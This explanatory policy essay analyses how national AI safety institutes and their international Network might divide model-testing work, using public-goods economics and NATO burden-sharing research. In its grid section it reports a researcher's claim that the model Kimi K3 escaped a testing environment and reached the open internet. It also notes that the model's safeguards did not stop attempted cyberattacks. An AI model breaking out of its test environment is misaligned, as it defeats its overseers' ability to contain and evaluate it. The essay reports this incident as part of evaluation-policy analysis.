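# How national AI safety institutes can divide their work without free-riding or deadlock

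## The institutes, their Network and what it can decide

An AI safety institute is a government office that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Ten governments, counting the European Union as one, now run such an institute or a similar office. They cooperate in a voluntary group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Most of the offices started small, and they study many of the same models, so they have good reason to divide the work. But no one can order them to do so, and they have published very few rules for dividing it by agreement.

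### What an institute does

CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a survey of the founding members by a Washington think tank, lists nine functions that the offices might perform. Most offices planned to perform the same seven, which amount to researching AI safety, testing models, and writing and promoting guidance. Only the EU's office would also investigate breaches of domestic rules.

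The American office is in a standards agency, the British one in a ministry, the South Korean one in a publicly funded research organisation, and the Singaporean one in a university centre, so their staff probably differ in how far they can commit their governments. Some of the offices do not have "safety" in their names (Britain's is the AI Security Institute, America's the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI), but their work is similar enough for one term to cover them all.

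An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The evaluator chooses a question to answer, gives the model a set of tasks under fixed conditions and scores the results. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute recently compared the cyber skills of leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If a government's testers find a dangerous skill in a closed model, and the gap holds, the government has perhaps half a year before anyone with suitable hardware can run a model with the same skill.

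That comparison needed only models already on the market. Other tests require pre-release access, which is permission to test a model before the public can use it. If testers find a flaw then, the developer can repair it before anyone exploits it. After release the repair comes late, and a developer cannot recall model weights it has published. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that the British institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release testing, but has no legal power to make companies share a model and relies on their goodwill. Another government can weaken that goodwill. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the Trump administration asked American developers to keep unreleased models from the British testers, then withdrew the request in October 2026.

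### How the Network arose

The institutes first worked in pairs. The United States and Britain signed a memorandum in April 2024, and Britain formed partnerships with Canada and France. CSIS expected a wider group to bring the institutes two main gains: shared definitions of what a test involves, and economies of scale, since offices that coordinate need not each research everything. *Safer together*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, adds the argument that a security breach in an AI system used in many countries could do harm far from where it began.

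The wider group originated at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, when ten countries and the European Union endorsed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government. They expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". They also listed steps that their cooperation "may include", such as sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and creating evaluations together, but did not commit to any of them.

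The launch followed in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as the first chair. The members adopted a mission statement, which the Government of Canada published as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). It covers research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries outside the group. On testing, the members planned to work towards common best practices, and allowed that this might extend to joint exercises and to sharing the results of tests at home. Every one of the four headings carries the qualifier "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so a member that keeps a result to itself breaks no promise. The members had settled little about governance. In the American fact sheet for the launch, NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* (2024), structure and the frequency of meetings appear as matters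 still to discuss. (NIST is the standards agency that houses the American institute.)

In early December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS. They confirmed the Network's present name, which replaced International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and Britain became Network Coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) presented the change as a new focus on the science of measurement. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) was more pointed, stating that CAISI's aim in the Network is to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

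The San Diego talks produced eight points of agreement and five open questions, which Britain's AI Security Institute set out in February 2026 in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The members agreed, for instance, that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they begin, and should report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the test. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul, alongside another research conference, ICML. By then they had finished a first best practice document, and they chose AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, as their next main subject.

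Nearly all of this concerns how to test. Neither the San Diego nor the Seoul account describes any decision about which member tests what. The nearest thing to a division of labour appears in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), which reports that three institutes each wrote a paper on one of the five open questions. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems rather than models alone, Canada's about what evaluators should disclose, and France's about what to prioritise when resources are short. The account mentions no paper on the other two questions.

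### Members and absentees

Four of the ten members are in Asia and the Pacific: Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia. The other six are Britain, France, the European Union, the United States, Canada and Kenya. Membership has not changed since the launch. It differs slightly from the list of governments that endorsed the Seoul Statement. Germany and Italy endorsed the statement but take part only through the European Union, while Kenya joined without having endorsed it. France has its own seat and is also represented through the EU.

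China and India are the largest countries outside the Network, even though India hosted the AI Impact Summit of February 2026, where the members planned to hold their next meeting. China's absence has more to do with rivalry. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, expected the United States and its allies to be reluctant to admit the Chinese government, and suggested bringing in Chinese researchers and university centres as associates or observers instead. Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *AISIs’ Roles in Domestic and International Governance*, name the Chinese AI Safety Network as a body that may play a similar role to the institutes.

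China's absence from the Network matters for ordinary testing. Both open models in the British cyber comparison come from Chinese developers. Any institute can download and test them after release, but a Chinese member could arrange earlier access or report worrying results to the developers. An American office that means to "counter authoritarian influence" through the Network is unlikely to propose adding one.

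China and the United States discuss AI through separate talks. They held a first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, after a summit in Washington, the two governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a further dialogue on risks and benefits, due in November, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear at the announcement which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. A channel of this kind could carry a warning about a model, but it does not give either country's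 testers a share in the other's work.

### How the Network decides

Shortly before the San Francisco launch, CSIS wrote that the Network, which still had no chair, decided by default through consensus or opting in. Consensus lets any one of the ten members block a common decision. Opting in removes that veto, because the members who want a project run it without the others, but it obliges no one to help. Adan and colleagues found no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions, and thought the Network "better conceptualized as a gathering" than as an entity.

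Both papers proposed something firmer. Adan and colleagues wanted tiers of membership, in which countries with established institutes would vote, newer entrants would join working groups but not vote, and companies and others would attend as observers. They also wanted a secretariat and some joint funding. CSIS wanted each member's influence to grow with the money, staff and expertise it contributed, which would have favoured the United States and Britain.

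The members have not publicly adopted either plan. Their accounts of the San Diego meeting, the February 2026 consensus list and the second Seoul meeting contain no voting rule or admission procedure. The visible change since 2024 is that a coordinator has replaced the chair. Britain described itself as coordinator "in 2026" but did not explain what a coordinator may decide alone or how the members would choose the next one.

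The Network isn't based on a treaty either. In its mission statement, the members describe it as a forum and use the words "plan", "intend" and "hope" for what they will do. A member that ignored the statement entirely would face embarrassment at most.

The members have not announced a common budget either. At the launch, governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as AI-generated images and voices, to support an agenda the members had agreed on. According to NIST's breakdown, each funder kept control of its own part, and none of the money went into a shared fund that the Network could spend on, for example, a test that no single member wanted to pay for. The United States designated $3.8 million through its aid agency, South Korea promised $1.8 million a year for four years through its own institute's programme, and Australia was spending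 about $1.4 million a year through its national science agency. The rest came from philanthropies and an industry-backed fund.

The Network has no power over companies, and neither do most of its members. The exception is the EU's member, the AI Office. CFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network* points out that the AI Office, unlike the national institutes, has the task of enforcing binding law, the EU AI Act, which includes rules for advanced models. The other nine members cannot direct this work, because the AI Office's authority comes from EU law and serves EU purposes. Its role might also make a company that shows a model informally to a technical office hesitate, if the results could reach an enforcement agency.

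The members can therefore decide only a few things together. They can choose a name and a coordinator, set an agenda, and publish texts that all ten accept. Each member decides for itself which models to test, what to do with the results and how much to spend. Members that want closer cooperation can arrange it in pairs, as Britain and Canada did again in October 2026. In the UK government's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two countries promised to share information on risks and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

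### Free-riding, duplication, neglect and deadlock

An arrangement this loose can go wrong in several ways, and a remedy for one may worsen another.

Free-riding means benefiting from work that others pay for while contributing less than one could. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that safety non-profits around the world have adopted evaluation tools published by Britain's institute. Using these tools is not free-riding, since the institute released them for others to use. But a well-funded institute would be free-riding if it ran all its tests with British software and other members' test questions, and never wrote any of its own. If enough members did this, the supply of new tests would shrink.

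Duplication means repeating work without learning anything more from it. For example, two institutes might each spend three weeks checking whether the same new model helps with cyberattacks, without knowing about each other's work. Deliberately repeating a test to see whether the first result holds is not duplication in this sense, and is often worth the money. Adan and colleagues argued that sharing some results would reduce duplication and inform members who had no access to the model.

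Neglect occurs when everyone thinks a task is worth doing but nobody does it. The members agree that evaluations should consider different languages, because a model's safeguards may work in one and fail in another. They also agree that evaluators have limited money, people and time. An institute with these limits will tend to test in the languages its own public speaks. Bengali has well over two hundred million speakers but is not an official language in any of the ten member jurisdictions, so a model's safeguards in Bengali could easily go untested unless someone takes on the job.

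Deadlock occurs when members cannot decide or act because at least one of them can block or delay. The San Diego talks came close to a small deadlock. Participants thought standard templates for test reports would be useful, but the AI Security Institute recorded that they "did not reach consensus on how flexible report templates should be". There is no sign that anyone was obstructing, and the members finished other guidance within months. The disagreement would become a deadlock if the members had to agree on one template before they could compare results and a single institute refused.

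### Why regulators are a useful comparison

Data protection authorities, financial supervisors and drug regulators have faced these same difficulties for decades. The companies they oversee operate in many countries. The authority where a company is based usually knows it best, authorities elsewhere are responsible for the people it affects there, and none has the staff to examine everything. They have tried putting one authority in charge of a case, inspecting together and accepting each other's findings, and there is a long record of how each method worked. The main difference is that these regulators have legal powers. A drug regulator can keep a medicine off the market until the maker hands over its trial data, and in EU data protection a shared board can issue rulings that national authorities must follow. Most AI safety institutes can only ask, so anyone who borrows a method from the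 regulators has to work out how much of its success depended on those powers.

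## Which kinds of shared work invite free-riding

Members are tempted to free-ride on some of the institutes' tasks but hardly at all on others, depending largely on how their contributions combine. Economists worked this out for goods such as defence and disease control, and their results help predict where the Network needs rules about contributions.

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that no one can stop others from using. The economist Scott Barrett gives the example of a meteor shower in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). An evaluation tool that an institute has published online is also a public good. A state can tax its people to pay for such goods, but no one can tax countries. The supply of public goods shared between countries therefore depends on what each country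 chooses to give, and each has a reason to let the others pay.

### How contributions combine

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good available to everyone was the sum of what each person supplied. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that other rules for combining contributions matter in practice. Suppose three institutes contribute x₁, x₂ and x₃, and all three benefit from the resulting amount, X.

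- By sum, X = x₁ + x₂ + x₃. If the institutes spend 100, 60 and 40 hours looking for flaws in a model, they have searched for 200 hours in total.
- By best effort, X = max(x₁, x₂, x₃). If each institute writes a test suite for the same skill, everyone will use the best one and the other two add little.
- By weakest member, X = min(x₁, x₂, x₃). If all three hold the same secret test questions, a thief will go to the institute with the poorest security.

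Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* has a chapter on each rule, using the terms "aggregate efforts", "single best efforts" and "weakest links". It also treats burden sharing and common standards separately.

Hirshleifer showed that members fall less far short of the ideal amount under the weakest-member rule than under the sum rule, and further short under the best-effort rule. The shortfalls differ because members lose different amounts by cutting back. An institute that lets its security slip below everyone else's lowers its own protection along with theirs, so it can't free-ride on their efforts. With a test suite, every institute except the one with the best suite can stop work and lose nothing.

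Barrett is more hopeful about best-effort goods. The United States developed the polio vaccines for its own population, and the whole world then used them. Both economists can be right, because the supply of such a good depends largely on whether one member wants it enough to pay for all of it.

### Three examples with three institutes

If a test suite costs 6 units of money and is worth 8 to the first institute and 3 to each of the others, the first institute builds it alone and is 2 better off. The others pay nothing and gain 3 each. They are free-riding, but this does no harm, since the suite exists and no one needs a second copy. Barrett's general condition is that a good will probably be provided if its value to the country that wants it most exceeds its cost.

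The first institute will still build the suite to meet its own needs. Suppose that adding more languages would cost another 2, and would be worth 0.5 to the first institute and 1.5 to each of the other two. No institute would add them alone, although they are worth 3.5 in total. Hirshleifer worried about this kind of shortfall. Work may also be delayed if two institutes would each be willing to pay for the whole suite, because each can wait for the other to start.

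If the suite again costs 6 but is worth 5, 4 and 3 to the three institutes, none will build it alone, even though its total value of 12 is twice the cost. Barrett expects countries to supply such goods if they can coordinate their payments, as European governments did when they founded the physics laboratory CERN under a 1953 treaty. The institutes could each pay half of what the suite is worth to them, or 2.5, 2 and 1.5.

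The arrangement is less stable than it looks because any two of the institutes value the suite at more than 6 between them, so each can hope that the other two will build it alone. They can guard against this by agreeing that no one pays unless all three do. But if one refused, the other two would still gain by building the suite, so an institute considering refusal may doubt that they would cancel. Barrett saw the same weakness in the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which other countries carried out after the United States had declined to join.

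The hardest case is work that comes in many small units. Suppose one unit of testing costs 3 and is worth 1.5 to each of the three institutes. The unit is worth 4.5 in total, but the institute that does the testing gets back only half of what it spends. The table shows one institute's gain or loss, depending on what the others do.

| Others that supply a unit | If this institute supplies one | If it does not |
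|---|---|---|
| None | −1.5 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 1.5 |
| Both | 1.5 | 3 |

The institute is 1.5 better off not testing, whatever the others do. If all three reason this way, each ends up with nothing, though each would have gained 1.5 if all had tested. Economists call this a prisoners' dilemma. Adding members increases the waste without giving any institute more reason to test. With ten members, a unit of testing would be worth 15 in total, but the institute that did the testing would still get only 1.5 of that.

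The institutes can avoid this in two ways. They can split the cost of every unit equally, so that each pays 1 and gains 1.5 per unit and all three want more testing. Or each can promise a unit of testing if the other two match it. If all three keep their promises, each pays 3 and gains 4.5. Both methods require checking that members have paid or done the work, and matching also requires members to stop if others do.

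### Why the largest member pays most

The three institutes in the last example were identical. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) examines what happens when alliance members differ in size, using NATO as its main case.

They imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, that pay the same price for each unit of defence. Big Atlantis values each unit more because it has more people and wealth to protect. Alone, each country would buy defence until one more unit was worth less to it than the price. In an alliance, each also benefits from what the other buys. Once Big Atlantis has bought the amount it wants, a further unit is worth less to Little Atlantis than the price, so Little Atlantis buys nothing. In a more realistic version, the smaller ally does contribute, because free protection leaves it with more money, some of which it spends on defence, but it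 still pays less than its share of the benefit. The total is also too small, because each ally stops buying when the next unit is no longer worth the price to itself, although it would still be worth the price to the two together.

Threats do not help the larger ally much. It values the common defence more than the smaller ally does, so it would lose more by withdrawing its contribution, and it could gain only a small addition from the smaller ally. Olson and Zeckhauser also thought moral appeals would fail, because smaller allies contribute little out of national interest. They recommended changing incentives instead.

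Their evidence came from 14 NATO members in 1964, when the United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence and Luxembourg spent 1.7%. Across the 14 members, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share spent on defence was .490, on a scale from −1 to 1. Portugal, the main exception, had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7%, partly because it was fighting an independence movement in Angola, which had nothing to do with NATO.

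For NATO's shared supply depots and pipelines, by contrast, the allies negotiated what percentage of the cost each would pay. The correlation between national income and the share of it spent on these facilities was −.538, so smaller economies tended to pay a larger share. Cost-sharing is one explanation, but the facilities stood in continental Europe, later became the property of the host countries and earned them foreign currency, so the smaller allies had other reasons to pay.

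The Network's one published set of pledges does not fit the rule about size either. South Korea pledged more over four years for research on synthetic content than the United States did, although the American economy is more than ten times as large. Because each government controlled its own money, South Korea may have wanted the research mainly for itself.

### What tests on alliances and in laboratories found

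Differences in defence spending are weak evidence of free-riding. HCSS, a Dutch think tank, sees signs of free-riding in Europe and notes that the United States spent $2,244 per head on defence in 2024, against an average of $593 among European NATO members. But as *Free-riding in alliances* (Plümper and Neumayer, 2015) explains, the United States keeps forces around the world for its own purposes and would outspend Denmark even if NATO did not exist. Olson and Zeckhauser found a correlation of .635 between a country's size and its defence share for 1960. Later work cited by Plümper and Neumayer used different data and found only .319 for 1960 and .099 for 1975, so the result depends on how one measures it.

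Plümper and Neumayer therefore looked at changes in spending instead of levels. They estimated how strongly each smaller ally responded from 1956 to 1988 when American spending grew, and when Soviet spending grew faster than American. They counted an ally as a free-rider if its two responses added up to less than 1. By this measure, all but one of the smaller allies were free-riders, but the smallest free-rode no more than the middle-sized ones. With Portugal left out, distance from the Soviet bloc mattered more than size, and allies close to it free-rode less.

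More recent estimates suggest that free-riding occurs but develops slowly. Kuokštytė and Kuokštis (2024), in *A spatiotemporal analysis of NATO member states' defense spending*, studied 27 allies up to 2021. When all of a country's allies permanently raise their spending by 1%, the country's own spending falls by about 0.016% at first and by a cumulative 0.21 to 0.31% over 15 years. Steady contributions in the first year or two of an agreement may therefore be a poor predictor of later ones. Kim and Sandler (2024), in *NATO Security Burden Sharing, 1991–2020*, still found free-riding after counting foreign aid and peacekeeping as contributions.

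Free-riding also depends on the type of spending. *A spatial analysis of NATO burden sharing at the operational levels* (George and Sandler, 2024) found the most free-riding on equipment and the least on infrastructure, where one ally's spending can hardly replace another's. If the same holds for AI safety institutes, they will rely on each other most for software that works anywhere and least for tests that fit only one country's language or laws.

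The evidence for free-riding is weaker outside NATO. *Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances* (Alley, 2021) examined 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007 and found little sign that members with a small share of the combined economy free-rode. Low spending also doesn't always mean free-riding. *Free Riding, Network Effects, and Burden Sharing in Defense Cooperation Networks* (Kinne and Kang, 2023) found that countries with bilateral defence agreements spent less when their partners also had agreements with each other. The main reason appeared to be that countries that had already aligned their standards could train and operate together more cheaply. An institute whose testing budget falls after it adopts common tools may be saving money in the same way.

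Free-riding also seems to depend on whether a country can be shut out of the benefit. Barbara Elias collected 144 requests that the United States made to local allies in the wars in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan. The allies free-rode on 45% of them, and how likely they were to do so depended on whether the United States could exclude them from the benefit. Institutes can exclude each other from unpublished tests and results, but not from anything they have put online.

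Laboratory experiments can separate the three ways of combining contributions more cleanly than data on alliances can. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had players contribute in turn under each rule. The results strongly confirmed the theory, which predicts the least free-riding under the weakest-member rule and the most under best effort. Harrison and Hirshleifer suggested that people free-ride far less than traditional theory predicts partly because many real goods do not follow the sum rule. The experiments tested only willingness to contribute, since every player had the money, whereas a new institute may want to protect shared secrets but lack the staff or equipment to do it.

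### The Network's tasks and their remedies

Broad functions such as testing and research each include tasks with different incentives, so it is better to sort the institutes' tasks one by one.

| Task | How contributions combine | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Writing test software, general test suites and guidance | Best effort | Share the cost if no member would pay alone |
| Searching models for flaws | Mostly sum | Matched contributions |
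| Testing in many languages, monitoring incidents | Sum | Matched contributions, divided into named jobs |
| Protecting unpublished tests and reports of flaws | Weakest member | Help for the weakest |
| Using the same terms and report formats | None of the three | Agreement on a standard |

Software and guidance probably need the least intervention, because members have already published some of each without waiting for others to pay. Work on the two open questions from San Diego that still have no reported paper may be like the suite worth 5, 4 and 3, which every member would welcome but none would buy alone. Cost-sharing suits such cases because the members can specify the product and its price in advance.

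Searching for flaws is harder to classify. It resembles a best-effort task because once one institute has found a flaw and told the others, no one needs to find it again. But no one knows beforehand who will find it, and every extra hour of searching improves the chances. An institute with a small team can excuse itself from searching on the grounds that its hours make little difference, so members should promise hours or staff on condition that others do the same.

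Language coverage has the same problem, but members can reduce it by dividing the work into specific jobs. Any institute can do a little less towards a goal like "more testing in neglected languages", whereas "a test of cyber safeguards in Bengali by June" is a job that one institute can finish for everybody. Barrett makes a similar point about climate change, where developing a particular technology may be easier to achieve than continuously reducing emissions. If the Bengali test costs more than it is worth to any one member, the institutes still have to share its cost or trade it for another job. Even then they may undervalue it, since most of the people it would protect live outside the ten jurisdictions.

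When institutes share secrets, the stronger ones can gain by paying for better security at the weaker ones. Rich countries gained in this way from smallpox eradication, another weakest-member good. According to figures Barrett takes from a history of the campaign, international assistance to poor countries' programmes came to about $98 million, and eradication then saved industrial countries alone about $350 million a year, mainly because they could stop vaccinating. An institute with good security could similarly lend engineers or secure computers to one without. This works if the weak member lacks money or skill. If it is careless or unwilling, the others will have to decide whether to give it the secrets at all.

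Common terms and report formats raise no free-riding problem, because an institute gains from a shared format only by using it. Barrett compares such standards to the side of the road people drive on. Members may still disagree about which format to choose, as they did in San Diego, but settling that disagreement does not require making anyone contribute.

### When governments want the work for themselves

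The argument so far assumes that each institute cares only about the result, whoever produces it. Governments probably want more than that, and may also value staff who know how to test a model, the prestige of finding something first, or knowledge that does not depend on another country's goodwill. *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay published on the OECD's AI policy site around the time of the Seoul summit, points out that only authorised government bodies can carry out some tests involving national security. Washington has also asked American developers to keep unreleased models from British testers, if only briefly, which gives other governments more reason to want their own evidence.

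These motives weaken free-riding. Take the unit of testing that costs 3 and gives each institute 1.5. If the institute that does the work also gains experience worth 2 to its government, it receives 3.5 in total and will go ahead without any agreement. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded from the same reasoning that allies who distrust each other somewhat may contribute more in total than allies in complete harmony, because each wants forces of its own.

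But the same motives increase duplication. A second institute can use the suite that the first built alone for 6, but if having built its own is worth a further 7 to its government, it will spend another 6 on a similar one. No one learns anything more about any model from the second suite, but building it is reasonable for the second government, which gets 7 for 6. That government would do better still if it could gain the same experience by sending two engineers to help build the first suite, at a cost of 2. It would then be contributing to the Network's one suite instead of duplicating it.

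This works only for motives that a joint project can satisfy. Engineers can learn on someone else's project, and a joint report can name every institute that took part. But a government that wants evidence no ally can withhold will still want to run some tests itself. Prestige may also draw institutes to the same famous models while less visible work, such as the Bengali test, goes undone. No government has published what it would pay for any of these benefits, so the members cannot calculate how far the benefits offset free-riding. But they can ask each institute which tasks it would do even if no one else contributed, and use cost-sharing and matched promises only for the rest. Some members may understate what they would do alone, hoping that others will pay for it.

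## Listing the work and deciding what is done once, twice or everywhere

An institute can do a job for the others only if it has the money, staff and access to models that the job needs. The ten members differ widely in all three, and the American institute has become a much less dependable partner during 2026. The members therefore need to take stock of what each institute has before they can divide the work.

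### What each member can contribute

The latest comparable figures for most members are two years old and come from CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, which covered six offices in detail. The British figures are newer. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in June 2025 that Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) would get £240 million, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported a further £120 million in October 2026. The ministry that houses the institute says it has over a hundred technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models (DSIT, 2026).

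| Member | Money | Staff | Power over developers | Access to models | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £240m (2025), £120m more (2026) | Over 100 technical (2026) | None (2026) | Agreements with major developers (2026) | Pre-release tests, cyber, criminal misuse |
| United States | $10m a year (2026) | Under a third of Britain's (2026) | None (2026) | Voluntary agreements (2026) | National security, Chinese models, standards |
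| European Union | €46.5m to set up (2024) | — | Enforces the AI Act (2024) | — | Regulation, models posing "systemic risk" |
| Canada | C$50m over five years (2024) | — | — | — | — |
| Singapore | S$50m to set up (2022) | — | None (2024) | Had attacked one leading model to find flaws (2024) | Testing, tracing AI-made content |
| Japan | Unclear (2024) | — | None (2024) | — | Designing evaluations, possible standards |
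| France | Unclear (2024) | — | None (2024) | — | New tests, regular evaluation campaigns |
| Australia, Kenya, South Korea | — | — | — | — | — |

A dash means the figure is missing from the table, though the member may well have published it. The "main emphasis" entries describe what each office works on and are not promises to cover a subject so that the others can leave it alone.

Published comparisons of the British and American budgets nearly agree, although they give different ratios. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carries the original Associated Press report, puts the American budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British one. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British budget at almost six times the American one, because it adds half of a two-year $10 million loan to the American side. Both ratios imply a British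 budget of $80 million to $90 million a year. If the £240 million covers four years, it comes to about $80 million a year, which is within that range.

UK AISI has enough money to test for several risks at once and still give outside researchers grants, which it says total over £15 million. Most other members will have to choose a few subjects.

### The American institute in 2026

Transformer describes CAISI's technical staff as some of the strongest in Washington, but the office has had little stability. In April the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July. In an August letter to the Commerce Secretary, Congressman Ro Khanna (2026) noted that the head of NIST was standing in. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the post still had no permanent holder. By then the government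 had renamed the office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Its publications became irregular at the same time. In June The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out a new executive order on AI (summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). At the end of the month the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter urging the White House to let CAISI publish the research. CAISI and UK AISI still published a joint assessment of a Chinese model on 23 July, but the Associated Press wrote in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

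Two former officials cited in the same report said the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had already relayed a story that three senior officials would move there. Supporters of the change expect CAISI to gain prominence and perhaps money, while critics fear that politicians will alter or mute its findings.

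For the other members, whether CAISI tests models matters less than whether they can see the results. Transformer's sources said in July that the testing was continuing. Britain may still receive results privately, because its memorandum with the United States covers sharing research and testing. A member with no such agreement has to wait for a public report. The administration's AI Action Plan told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and censorship, and to publish its evaluations as appropriate, but according to Khanna's letter, its latest evaluations left this out. An institute that had been leaving the subject to the Americans would have lost its source without notice.

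### Finding duplication and neglect

Members can look for overlaps and gaps with a grid that lists the risks down the side and the steps of the work across the top. They write in each cell which institutes have done that step for that risk. If a cell has several names, they ask whether each institute learned something the others had not. If a cell is empty, they ask whether anyone should start that work.

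The grid below is a first attempt, based on published work. "Declared" means a member has announced a team or a concern. A question mark means someone needs to ask the members before calling the cell empty.

| Risk | Building tests | Running tests | Checking safeguards | Watching deployed systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Britain | Britain and the United States, separately and together; Japan and the EU (declared) | Britain and the United States together | ? |
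| Biological | ? | Britain, the United States, Japan, the EU (declared) | ? | ? |
| Loss of control | Guidance on testing agents (declared) | Britain, the United States, Japan, the EU (declared) | ? | ? |
| Fraud | ? | Joint exercises; Britain (declared) | ? | ? |
| Languages | ? | Joint exercises | Joint exercises | ? |

Cyber testing is the crowded cell. CAISI tested the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, partly for cyber skills, and Britain ran its own comparison of open models in 2026. When Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2 Thinking, released Kimi K3 in July 2026, UK AISI announced that it would test that model too. The two institutes then did much of the work together. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.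 Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Two separate teams would probably have spent twice the money to learn much the same thing, so a crowded cell need not be wasteful when institutes share the work.

The same model also shows what a crowded row can leave out. According to Khanna's letter, an outside researcher reported in August that Kimi K3 had escaped a testing environment and reached the open internet. The joint assessment dealt with cyber skills and did not cover this behaviour, which belongs in the row for loss of control. More testing staff might not have helped. Adan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that existing methods could not adequately assess whether AI systems might act autonomously in unexpected ways. If that is still true, this row is short of good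 tests, and money should go first to developing them.

The last column is the most likely to be empty. NIST has reviewed current practices and challenges in monitoring, but that review covers methods and does not monitor any system in use. Institutes are also badly placed to do the monitoring, because developers hold the records of what users ask and what the models do.

The biological row may be fuller than it looks. Canada's institute has advised evaluators to withhold sensitive details of biological, chemical and cyber tests, and governments have obvious reasons to keep such work quiet. Britain's planned £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab does not resolve the uncertainty, because its announced purpose is to use AI for detection, not to test what a model would help a user do. A grid built from public documents will exaggerate neglect wherever the work is secret. The members could correct this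 by filling in the grid privately, giving only the risk, the step and the month in which they last finished something, which would not reveal a method or a result.

### When a second test is worth its cost

The political scientist Martin Landau argued in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) that a second unit doing the same job can make a system far more reliable than any of its parts. The units must fail independently, so that whatever disables one leaves the other working. Landau was disputing administrators' tendency to treat any overlap between offices as waste.

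Suppose that a test misses a dangerous ability 20% of the time. If a second test has the same miss rate and is independent of the first, the chance that both miss the ability is 0.20 × 0.20, or 4%. If the institutes share tools, and the second test misses 60% of what the first missed, the chance is 0.20 × 0.60, or 12%. The second team does the same amount of work in both cases, but with shared tools it lowers the chance of a miss by 8 percentage points instead of 16.

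Whether that is worth paying for depends on how common the ability is and how much harm missing it would do. Suppose one new model in ten has the ability, and missing it does harm worth 100 times the price of a test.

| Test | Chance of a miss afterwards | Harm avoided, in test prices |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 8 |
| Second, independent | 4% | 1.6 |
| Second, shared tools | 12% | 0.8 |
| Third, independent of both | 0.8% | 0.32 |

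On these invented figures, an independent second test is worth more than it costs, but a second test with shared tools is not, nor is a third test. If the harm were ten times greater, all three would be worth more than they cost. Repeating a test therefore makes most sense for the most serious risks and for teams that work differently.

Having a second institute repeat a test is also a poor way to reduce the effect of chance. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is one in ten, ten attempts would all fail about 35% of the time, and twenty would all fail about 12% of the time. The first institute can get that improvement by running ten more attempts itself. A second team is useful for catching mistakes that extra attempts would only repeat, such as a badly written task or clumsy instructions to the model.

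Using too little computing power is another such mistake. In July 2026 UK AISI warned that cheap evaluations may understate what a model can do, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)). Two institutes that stop their tests at the same low limit on computing power will tend to miss the same abilities, even if their staff are entirely separate.

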